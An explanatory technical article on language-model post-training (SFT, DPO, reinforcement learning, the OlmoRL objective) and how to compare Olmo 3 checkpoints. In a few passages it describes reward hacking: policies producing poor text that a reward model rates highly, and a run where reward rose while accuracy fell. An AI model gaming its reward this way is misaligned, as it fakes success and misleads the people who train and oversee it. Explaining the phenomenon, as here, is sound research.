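# Post-training with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and how to compare the resulting checkpoints

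## What happens to a language model after pretraining, and what is a checkpoint?

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pretraining to make it useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or work through a problem. It usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on its score. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

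Researchers compare checkpoints to find out which stage gave a model some ability or habit. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On average, post-training made the models worse at telling the two apart. For the two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage, Laubrock traced the change to SFT.

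### The base model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

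p(text) = p(token 1) · p(token 2 | token 1) · p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) · …

To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

A base model is a model before post-training begins. Olmo 3 is a well-documented family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens with long documents. For the first 32B Think model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine days.

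The next-token prediction objective takes no account of what a user wants. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example from GPT-3, the company's large 2020 model. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and several similar requests. This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could well come from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user has in mind. Making a model larger does not by itself solve this problem, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. That paper describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning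 GPT-3 first on demonstrations and then with rankings of its outputs.

The contrast is less sharp today than it was with GPT-3. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Their base models already score 75.5% (7B) and 80.6% (32B) on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. So "base model" refers to a stage in the developer's schedule, and a model at that stage may already have been trained on many questions with answers. Earlier work that Laubrock cites found that a suitable prompt, or a few well-chosen examples, can produce much of a finished assistant's behaviour in a base model.

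### One word problem, three kinds of training

Suppose the prompt is "A baker has 24 rolls, sells 15 and bakes 8 more. How many rolls are there now?" A base model may continue with the answer or with a second exercise about a baker.

For SFT, the developer needs the prompt and a finished answer, such as "24 − 15 = 9, and 9 + 8 = 17, so there are 17 rolls." As in pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token. Training raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The target is this exact wording, so an equally correct solution in other words does not count as a success. People can write these answers, but other models now write many of them. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the team, describes the main Olmo 3 recipes as distilled from a range of leading open and closed models.

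For DPO, the developer needs two answers to the same problem. In this case, one answer is 17 and the other is 47, which comes from adding up all three numbers. A label marks the first as preferred, and training raises its probability relative to the second. Only the comparison matters, so the preferred answer need not be very good. According to Interconnects, the Olmo team took the preferred reasoning answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, rather than asking people to judge each pair.

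For RL, the developer needs only the final answer, 17, and not a written solution. The model writes, say, eight answers. A small program extracts the final number from each and gives 1 point if it is 17 and 0 otherwise. If five answers are right, training makes those five more likely and the other three less likely. This variant is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because an automatic check supplies the score. The program checks only the final number, so an answer that reaches 17 through two errors that cancel out gets the same score as one with sound reasoning.

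In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reward is a number assigned to an answer. It can come from a check like the one above or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model in training, like the eight attempts at the baker's problem, so they contain the mistakes that the model makes. Off-policy data come from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. The Qwen answers in the Olmo 3 pairs are off-policy. Such data can contain good solutions that the model in training would almost never have found.

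Training moves the policy away from where it started, and researchers commonly measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference model ρ, on one prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words: take answers as the policy would give them, ask how many times more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose the reference gives "17" and "47" a probability of one half each, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. With the two models swapped it comes to about 0.51, so a reported KL value means little without its direction.

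The divergence can also serve as a brake during training. In the set-up of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback, the policy starts from the weights of the SFT model, and RL then maximises the average of

(1 − β) · reward − β · KL(π ‖ SFT model),

where β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the price of drifting away. The penalty is optional. It exists because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy free to go anywhere may find unnatural or poor text that the reward model happens to rate highly. The field calls this reward hacking.

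### Checkpoints and their scores

Each training step updates the weights a little, using one batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights after a given step. Developers save many of them. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, released five small base models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

Comparisons of post-training mostly use the last checkpoint of each stage, and the developer decides when each stage ends. Olmo 3 Think 32B is the checkpoint from step 750 of an RL run. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released a few weeks later, comes from step 2,300 of the same run, after another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues stopped there because they had run out of computing budget, although performance had not yet levelled off. A released checkpoint may also combine weights from several points in training. For example, the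 team made the final 32B base model by averaging the weights from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921 of the long-document phase.

Researchers compare checkpoints by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends in part on the sampling temperature, T, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens when it draws them. The model computes a raw score z for each token, and the probability of drawing a token is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 1, they have about 0.86 and 0.14 at T = 0.6. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top token approaches 1. Ettinger and colleagues tested their post-trained models at T = 0.6 on most benchmarks, and Ai2 recommends the same setting to users.

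Because sampling is random, one checkpoint can solve a problem on the first try and fail on the second. The usual measure is therefore pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Drawing several answers per question gives a better estimate. On AIME, an American school math competition, Ettinger and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question, so a question the model solves 24 times scores 0.75. They drew ten answers per question on their programming benchmarks and one on most others.

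### What an open release contains

Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3*, argues that sharing only the end result hides what others need to adapt a model, and that developers should publish the whole "model flow", meaning every stage with its data and code. The table shows the start and end of each main line, based on Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly.

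| Model line | Base model | Final model, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
| Think 32B | Olmo-3-1125-32B | Olmo-3-32B-Think, later Olmo-3.1-32B-Think |
| Instruct 7B | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
| Instruct 32B | Olmo-3-1125-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct |

Ai2 also released two intermediate checkpoints in every line, one after SFT and one after DPO. Their names add "-SFT" or "-DPO" to the name of the final model (in the Think 32B line, to the earlier of the two names).

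Anyone can download and test these. Checkpoints saved partway through a stage are also available, under names such as `step_1375`. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and apply RL directly to the 7B base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and one for a mixture. Ettinger and colleagues started SFT for the Instruct models from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model because this gave better results. The step from the base model to an Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore contains two rounds of SFT, which the table does not show.

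Other models besides Olmo 3 also have public checkpoints from several stages of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists similar chains for the older Olmo 2 models and for Tülu 3, Ai2's post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps a separate repository for each post-training stage. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled 21 public checkpoints from seven model lines, with a base model, an SFT model and a later model from each.

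Most commercial developers publish much less. They commonly release the final model and keep the base and intermediate checkpoints confidential, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *BODHI* (2026) trained most of its own checkpoints for that reason. Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, its base model may not be public. Alibaba released Qwen3 32B without its base model, and Interconnects suspects it did so for competitive reasons. Training data are published even less often. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out a further problem with models that outsiders can use only through a company's interface. Without a base model for comparison, outsiders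 cannot separate the effects of post-training from everything else that makes one model different from another.

### Why a difference in scores is not yet an explanation

Each checkpoint reflects all the training before it, so the effect of a single stage is hard to judge even with a complete set of checkpoints. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 7B Think model scores 57.6 after SFT, 62.7 after DPO and 64.6 after RL. The 7B Instruct model scores 7.2, 20.4 and 32.5 after the same stages. RL appears to add about 2 points to the Think model and 12 to the Instruct model, although both come from the same base model. The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which scores 57.6, so the score fell by about 50 points during that stage. The new examples may have damaged the model's mathematical ability, or they may only have taught it to answer briefly, without the long working that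 hard problems need. The scores are consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, part of the later gain from RL may be the return of something the model could already do at the Think SFT checkpoint.

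## How do supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning each change a model?

SFT, DPO and RL all change a model by adjusting log π(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of this sum is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. A small step along the gradient makes the answer more likely, and a small step against it makes it less likely. The three methods differ in where the answers come from, which answers they make more or less likely, and how strongly they weight each one.

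### SFT: raising the probability of given answers

SFT takes its answers from a fixed set of examples and always pushes them up. For one example, it minimises the loss

L = − Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is token number t of the answer and y_<t stands for the answer's tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The earlier tokens always come from the example, even where the model would have written something else. The model therefore gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

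The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction data, writes this as a mask that multiplies each token's term by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's answer and by 0 if it belongs to the user's message. The model still takes the prompt as input, but it isn't trained to write prompts. In a conversation with several turns, the sum includes every assistant answer, and the model predicts each answer with all the earlier turns as input.

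Masking the prompt is common practice, though the evidence for it is mixed. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the prompt too, except for the fixed template markers. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) gave prompt tokens a weight between 0 and 1. On training data with short answers, small weights (0.01 to 0.5) worked best for multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, and weights near 1 worked best for benchmarks that need long answers. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared two runs of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 30,000 examples. The average score was 39.4 without the mask and 38.7 with it. The difference is small and comes from a single pair of runs, but it shows that two SFT checkpoints can differ in whether they were trained with the mask.

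SFT gives every token in the answer the same weight in the loss. In "24 − 15 = 9, and 9 + 8 = 17, so there are 17 rolls", the words "so there are" count as much as the number 17, because the loss contains no term for correctness. However, the push on the model's raw score for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 0.01 gets about ten times the push of one at 0.9. SFT therefore mostly changes predictions where the model gave the example's token a low probability, and an unusual turn of phrase can be as improbable as an unfamiliar step in the calculation. This is one reason a model picks up the style of its examples along with their content.

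Equal weight per token also gives long answers more influence than short ones. If a batch holds one answer of 50 tokens and one of 950, the long answer supplies 95% of the terms in the average. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an open model for reasoning and agent tasks, began SFT with this average over tokens, then switched to averaging within each conversation first, so that every conversation counts equally. In the example, a token of the short answer would then weigh 19 times as much as a token of the long one.

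Some developers have made the same switch by accident. Training programs often split a batch into portions, and a common bug averages the loss within each portion and then averages the results, instead of averaging over all the tokens in the batch. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this bug in three widely used training libraries, OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, whose developers fixed it in November 2025. The code came from pretraining, where every portion holds the same number of tokens and both methods give the same result. In SFT the portions hold different numbers of tokens, so two checkpoints can differ even though their developers report the same examples and the same loss.

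### DPO: from a reward to a loss on pairs

SFT can only push answers up. To also push bad answers down, a developer could train a reward model on human preferences and then run RL against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. They started from RL with a KL penalty, which maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward and π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint. Here the reward has a weight of 1, so β can be any positive number.

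The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers. The objective is therefore the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers to x. Solving this equation for r and inserting the result turns the objective into

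β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Suppose the reference model gives "17" and "47" a probability of one half each, and the reward is 1 for "17" and 0 for "47". The best policy then gives "17" a probability of 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.99995 when β = 0.1.

This solution is of little direct use, because Z(x) runs over every text the model could write. But the equation also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

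r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is the margin

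m = β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ),

and the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Minimising it fits the policy to the recorded preferences directly. The program needs no reward model and generates no text during training.

For example, if β = 0.1 and training has moved the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) to +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen answer is now about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 1/20 as likely. The margin is 0.1 · (2 + 3) = 0.5. The model's implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

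The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, both with strength β · σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the worked case. It approaches 1 as the model ranks a pair more firmly the wrong way round, so DPO gives the most weight to pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

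The result also depends heavily on settings. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on Ai2's Tülu 3 models, describes a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens, to counter the preference of human and AI judges for long answers. Ai2 used it with β = 5, which for a 50-token answer is equivalent to β = 0.1 in standard DPO. In tests on an early SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7, standard DPO lowered the score to 55.2. The length-normalised variant scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Training for one pass instead of three, with the other settings unchanged, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. A DPO checkpoint may therefore be weak because of poor settings rather than a problem with the method or the preference pairs.

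### Likelihood displacement

The chosen answer gained probability in the worked case, but the loss does not require this. Suppose the log-ratios are −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 · (−5 + 10) = 0.5, which gives the same preference probability of 0.62 and the same loss of 0.47, but the chosen answer is about 150 times less likely than it was under the reference model. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls while the preferred answers lose probability on average.

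The lost probability has to go to other answers. If those are as good as the preferred one, the displacement does no harm, and Razin and colleagues suspect that this is often the case in general instruction training. To see when it does harm, they trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

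This happens because of how a model scores words. Each token has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state at that point. Training on the pair moves the internal state along the difference between the vectors of "No" and "Never". What the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out in that difference, so the remaining direction may fit "Yes" better than "No".

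The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and making one refusal less likely made refusals in general less likely. Razin and colleagues then ranked the pairs by how similar the two answers are in the model's internal representation. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer also raised it, but by less.

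Other papers confirm the effect but propose different causes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows chosen and rejected answers losing probability together in Pythia-410M, a small research model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual answers over four passes through the data. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three, so longer training did not reverse the drop in that setting. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes besides similar answers, including the initial SFT model and limited model capacity. It also notes that earlier studies found DPO harmful to mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct and the lost probability easily shifts to wrong ones.

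The Olmo 3 results do not fit such a general rule. The 7B Think model improved on the 2025 AIME problems during DPO but lost 2 points on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. These scores can't show whether displacement took place, but anyone with both checkpoints and the preference pairs can check by computing the probabilities of the chosen answers before and after DPO.

### RL: pushing sampled answers by their score

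In RL the program samples an answer from the model, obtains its reward, and subtracts a baseline, which is roughly the reward to expect on that prompt. The difference is the advantage, A. The update then follows

average of A(x, y) · gradient of log π(y|x).

This is the policy gradient. Following it makes each sampled answer more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse, in proportion to the difference. If every advantage were 1, this would be SFT on the model's own answers. Computing the gradient doesn't require knowing how the reward depends on the text, so any check that returns a number can serve as the reward.

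Methods differ in how they obtain the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on human feedback, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. This saves the memory needed for the second network's weights, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, but it takes more samples per prompt.

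Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the problem with the baker's rolls and two of them reach the correct answer, 17. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, which average 0.25. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 · 0.75 = 6 · 0.25. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If a wrong attempt begins with a correct step, "24 − 15 = 9", and goes wrong only at the end, training makes the correct step less likely too. The difference between good and bad steps emerges only over many attempts, because good steps occur more often in answers that succeed.

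If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO therefore gets no signal from problems that are far too hard for the model, and as the model improves, it gets none from a growing number of easy problems too. To filter out easy problems before training the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from the DPO checkpoint and removed the prompts with more than five correct answers (a pass rate above 62.5%).

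The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two correct attempts in eight, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division gives more relative weight to problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If a problem's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its eight advantages, a problem with one correct attempt has a weight of 1.75 without the division, which is 44% of the weight of 4 for a problem with four correct attempts. With the division, the weights are 5.3 and 8, and the ratio rises to 66%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and recommends dropping the division.

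### The OlmoRL objective

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 models with OlmoRL, which builds on GRPO and adopts several changes from other groups. For a group of answers y_1, y_2, … to one prompt, it maximises

J = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_t min(w, ρ) · min( q · A_i, clip(q, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A_i ).

The sums run over all answers i and all their tokens t, and N is the total number of tokens in those answers. A_i is the answer's reward minus the group average, without the division by the standard deviation. The ratios w and q differ from token to token:

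q = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

w = π_old(token) according to the training program / π_old(token) according to the sampling program.

Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can change a token's probability. The policy that wrote the answers, π_old, is soon out of date because training keeps changing the weights. The ratio q corrects for this by measuring how much more or less likely a token has become. With ε = 0.2 on both sides and an advantage of +0.75, the inner minimum stays at 1.2 · 0.75 = 0.9 once q passes 1.2, so the gradient is zero and training stops raising the token's probability. With a negative advantage, training stops lowering the probability once q falls below 0.8. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, for instance to q = 1.5 with a negative advantage, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still lower the token's probability.

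OlmoRL sets the upper limit slightly further from 1 than the lower one, a change known as "clip higher". The upper limit matters most for rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 could not reach its limit even at a probability of 1. Raising the limit lets training increase the probability of unusual but successful steps by more.

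Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.25, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.0025 and each token of the long one gets −0.00025. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. OlmoRL instead uses a token-level loss, which divides by the total number of tokens so that every token counts equally, as in SFT.

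Answers often get longer during RL, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the averaging rule causes part of this growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper compares Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO and with a corrected version that omits the two divisions. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. The corrected version limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. The paper also found a division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although the PPO formula has none. It suggests that this division may have come from pretraining code, where the averaging bug in SFT also originated.

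**Truncated importance sampling.** Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio w, which is the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's, corrects for the difference. But if the training program assigns a token a probability of 0.02 and the sampling program assigned it 0.001, w is 20, and that token could dominate the update. OlmoRL therefore caps w at a fixed value ρ.

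Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the cap distorts updates on low-confidence tokens more than a cap that tightens as the model's confidence in a token rises. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) argues that all such corrections are applied after the model has generated its answers, so they can only reduce the weight of bad samples and may discard useful ones. The correction does not seem to have been decisive for Olmo 3. The original RL run for the 7B Think model did not use it, and a later run with the correction and faster infrastructure reached similar performance in about 6 days instead of 15.

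Standard GRPO includes the KL penalty. OlmoRL drops it, so the reference model no longer takes up memory. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty guards against the weaknesses of a learned reward model, and that a program that compares a number with the correct answer doesn't have those weaknesses. This argument only partly applies to Olmo 3, because some of its RL data is general chat, where another language model scores the answers between 0 and 1. Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless report that removing the penalty caused neither instability nor over-optimisation.

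Clipping limits each update relative to a recent version of the policy, but many small updates can still carry the model far from the checkpoint where RL began, so clipping does not replace the penalty. The reward alone also does not show that an unpenalised run is going well. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

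OlmoRL also discards groups whose attempts all score alike and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Without this, the number of useful answers per batch shrinks as training proceeds. The team found RL experiments too slow and expensive to test every choice separately, so the gains from the Olmo 3 RL stage can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

### Does it matter whether the data are fresh?

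DPO and GRPO differ in their formulas and, as usually run, in their data. Standard DPO is offline, meaning all pairs exist before training starts. GRPO is online, meaning the current model writes new answers throughout training. To separate the two differences, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the model that generates the pairs (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). Some runs used mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and others used ordinary user requests with answers scored by a reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Math500, a set of competition problems, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to general requests.

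| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, generator refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, generator refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

With fresh answers, DPO did as well as GRPO in mathematics and better on AlpacaEval, but with old answers it did clearly worse on both. The standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the gap of about 5 points between offline and online DPO is reliable, but the differences among the online methods are not. In mathematics, even refreshing the answers only every 100 steps was enough, with a score of 58.9. Offline DPO did worse because its pairs stopped matching the model as it changed. Another model's style can't explain the disadvantage, since the pairs came from the starting model itself. The study covers only one starting model,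 which had already been through post-training, and part of the gain on general requests may come from the reward model favoring long answers.

Sampling new pairs during training may also help limit likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial drop in the probability of chosen answers during online training on mathematics, and adding an SFT term brought no benefit. Razin and colleagues, whose refusal training failed, also used the model's own answers, but sampled them only before training. Had they sampled again during training, the harmful answers that were becoming more likely would have appeared in new pairs as the rejected answers, with refusals as the chosen ones.

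Pairs from another model are even further from what the trained model would write. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs from the smaller aya-3B. The model gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, whereas pairs from EuroLLM-9B itself had helped in 10 of 14 settings. The aya-3B pairs did work for aya-3B, improving it in 11 of 14 settings. The Tülu 3 team also got better results when their DPO data included answers from their own SFT model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. As the model improves, it samples good answers more often, which makes the next round of pairs more informative. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a method restricted to samples from the starting model can need exponentially more data.

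Offline training still has advantages, most obviously that it needs less compute. For the 32B Olmo 3 Think model, RL used about five times as much compute for generating answers as for training on them, and for the 7B model about 14 times. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with offline DPO for this reason. It sampled several attempts at each task from its SFT model and paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that much of the offline disadvantage may come from flaws in DPO's loss that a better offline method could fix.

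Online training is also limited to what the model can produce, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the model never produces a good answer, none of its pairs or groups will contain one. Training on the Olmo 3 pairs, which came entirely from two Qwen models, still improved the 7B Think model on most reasoning and coding tests, even though SFT on the better answers alone made it worse. So answers sampled from the current model are a strong advantage when it already succeeds sometimes, but outside data can matter more when it doesn't.

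| Method | Where the answers come from | Signal | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or other models, before training | Each token of the example, with equal weight | Never shows the model a wrong answer as wrong; passes on style and errors with the content |
| Offline DPO | Any source, before training | Which of two answers is better | Controls only relative probability; pairs become outdated |
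| Online DPO | The current model | Which of two answers is better | Needs sampling and scoring throughout; no pair if all attempts score alike |
| GRPO | The current or a very recent model | Each answer's reward compared with its group | No signal if all attempts score alike; same push for every token of an answer; costly sampling; errors in the reward |

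## In what order are the stages run, and why?

Developers usually run SFT first because RL gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves, and SFT makes some successes likely. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that what comes after SFT has changed several times since 2022, and more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before it. Lambert and Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3 at Ai2, discuss the reasons in a recorded conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

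### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

For InstructGPT (March 2022), OpenAI ran SFT on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and then ran PPO against that reward model. Each step depends on the one before, because comparisons are only useful once the model writes answers worth comparing, and RL can't start without a reward.

Meta kept the reward model for Llama 3 (July 2024) but ran no online RL. In each of six rounds, it sampled several answers per prompt and kept those the reward model rated highest (rejection sampling). It then ran SFT on the selected answers, followed by DPO. Each round used the best models from the previous one, so the data reflected changes in the model to some extent, as in online training. Because Llama 3 went through DPO six times, comparing any two checkpoints cannot isolate DPO's overall effect.

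Tülu 3 (November 2024) runs SFT, DPO and RLVR once each. On Interconnects, Lambert attributes this simplicity partly to Ai2's size. Ai2 wanted to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3 but could not put as many people on it, so it settled on three clear stages that build on each other. Ai2's models are convenient to study because they have a single checkpoint per stage, but this is partly a result of limited staff, and larger developers may work quite differently.

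### Reinforcement learning moves to the centre

With DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek made RL the main source of improvement. It first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without any SFT. The result, R1-Zero, supplied reasoning examples for the main run, which had four stages:

1. SFT on a set of reasoning examples, known as a "cold start"
2. RL on reasoning problems
3. SFT on answers selected by rejection sampling
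4. a final round of RL

The first stage uses SFT to prepare the model for RL, and the third uses it to consolidate and clean up what RL has produced. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models with SFT.

The Olmo team added reasoning to the Tülu 3 sequence instead of rebuilding this recipe. Lambert considers that approach easier but thinks it has a lower performance ceiling. He also doubts that an RL-first recipe would have helped at Olmo's sizes of 7B to 32B. Neither judgement comes from an experiment that ran both recipes on the same base model.

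### DPO's decline

Olmo 3 still uses DPO, but Timbers says on Interconnects that the leading recipes began to drop it around the time of R1. Their developers now include preferences in the RL reward instead.

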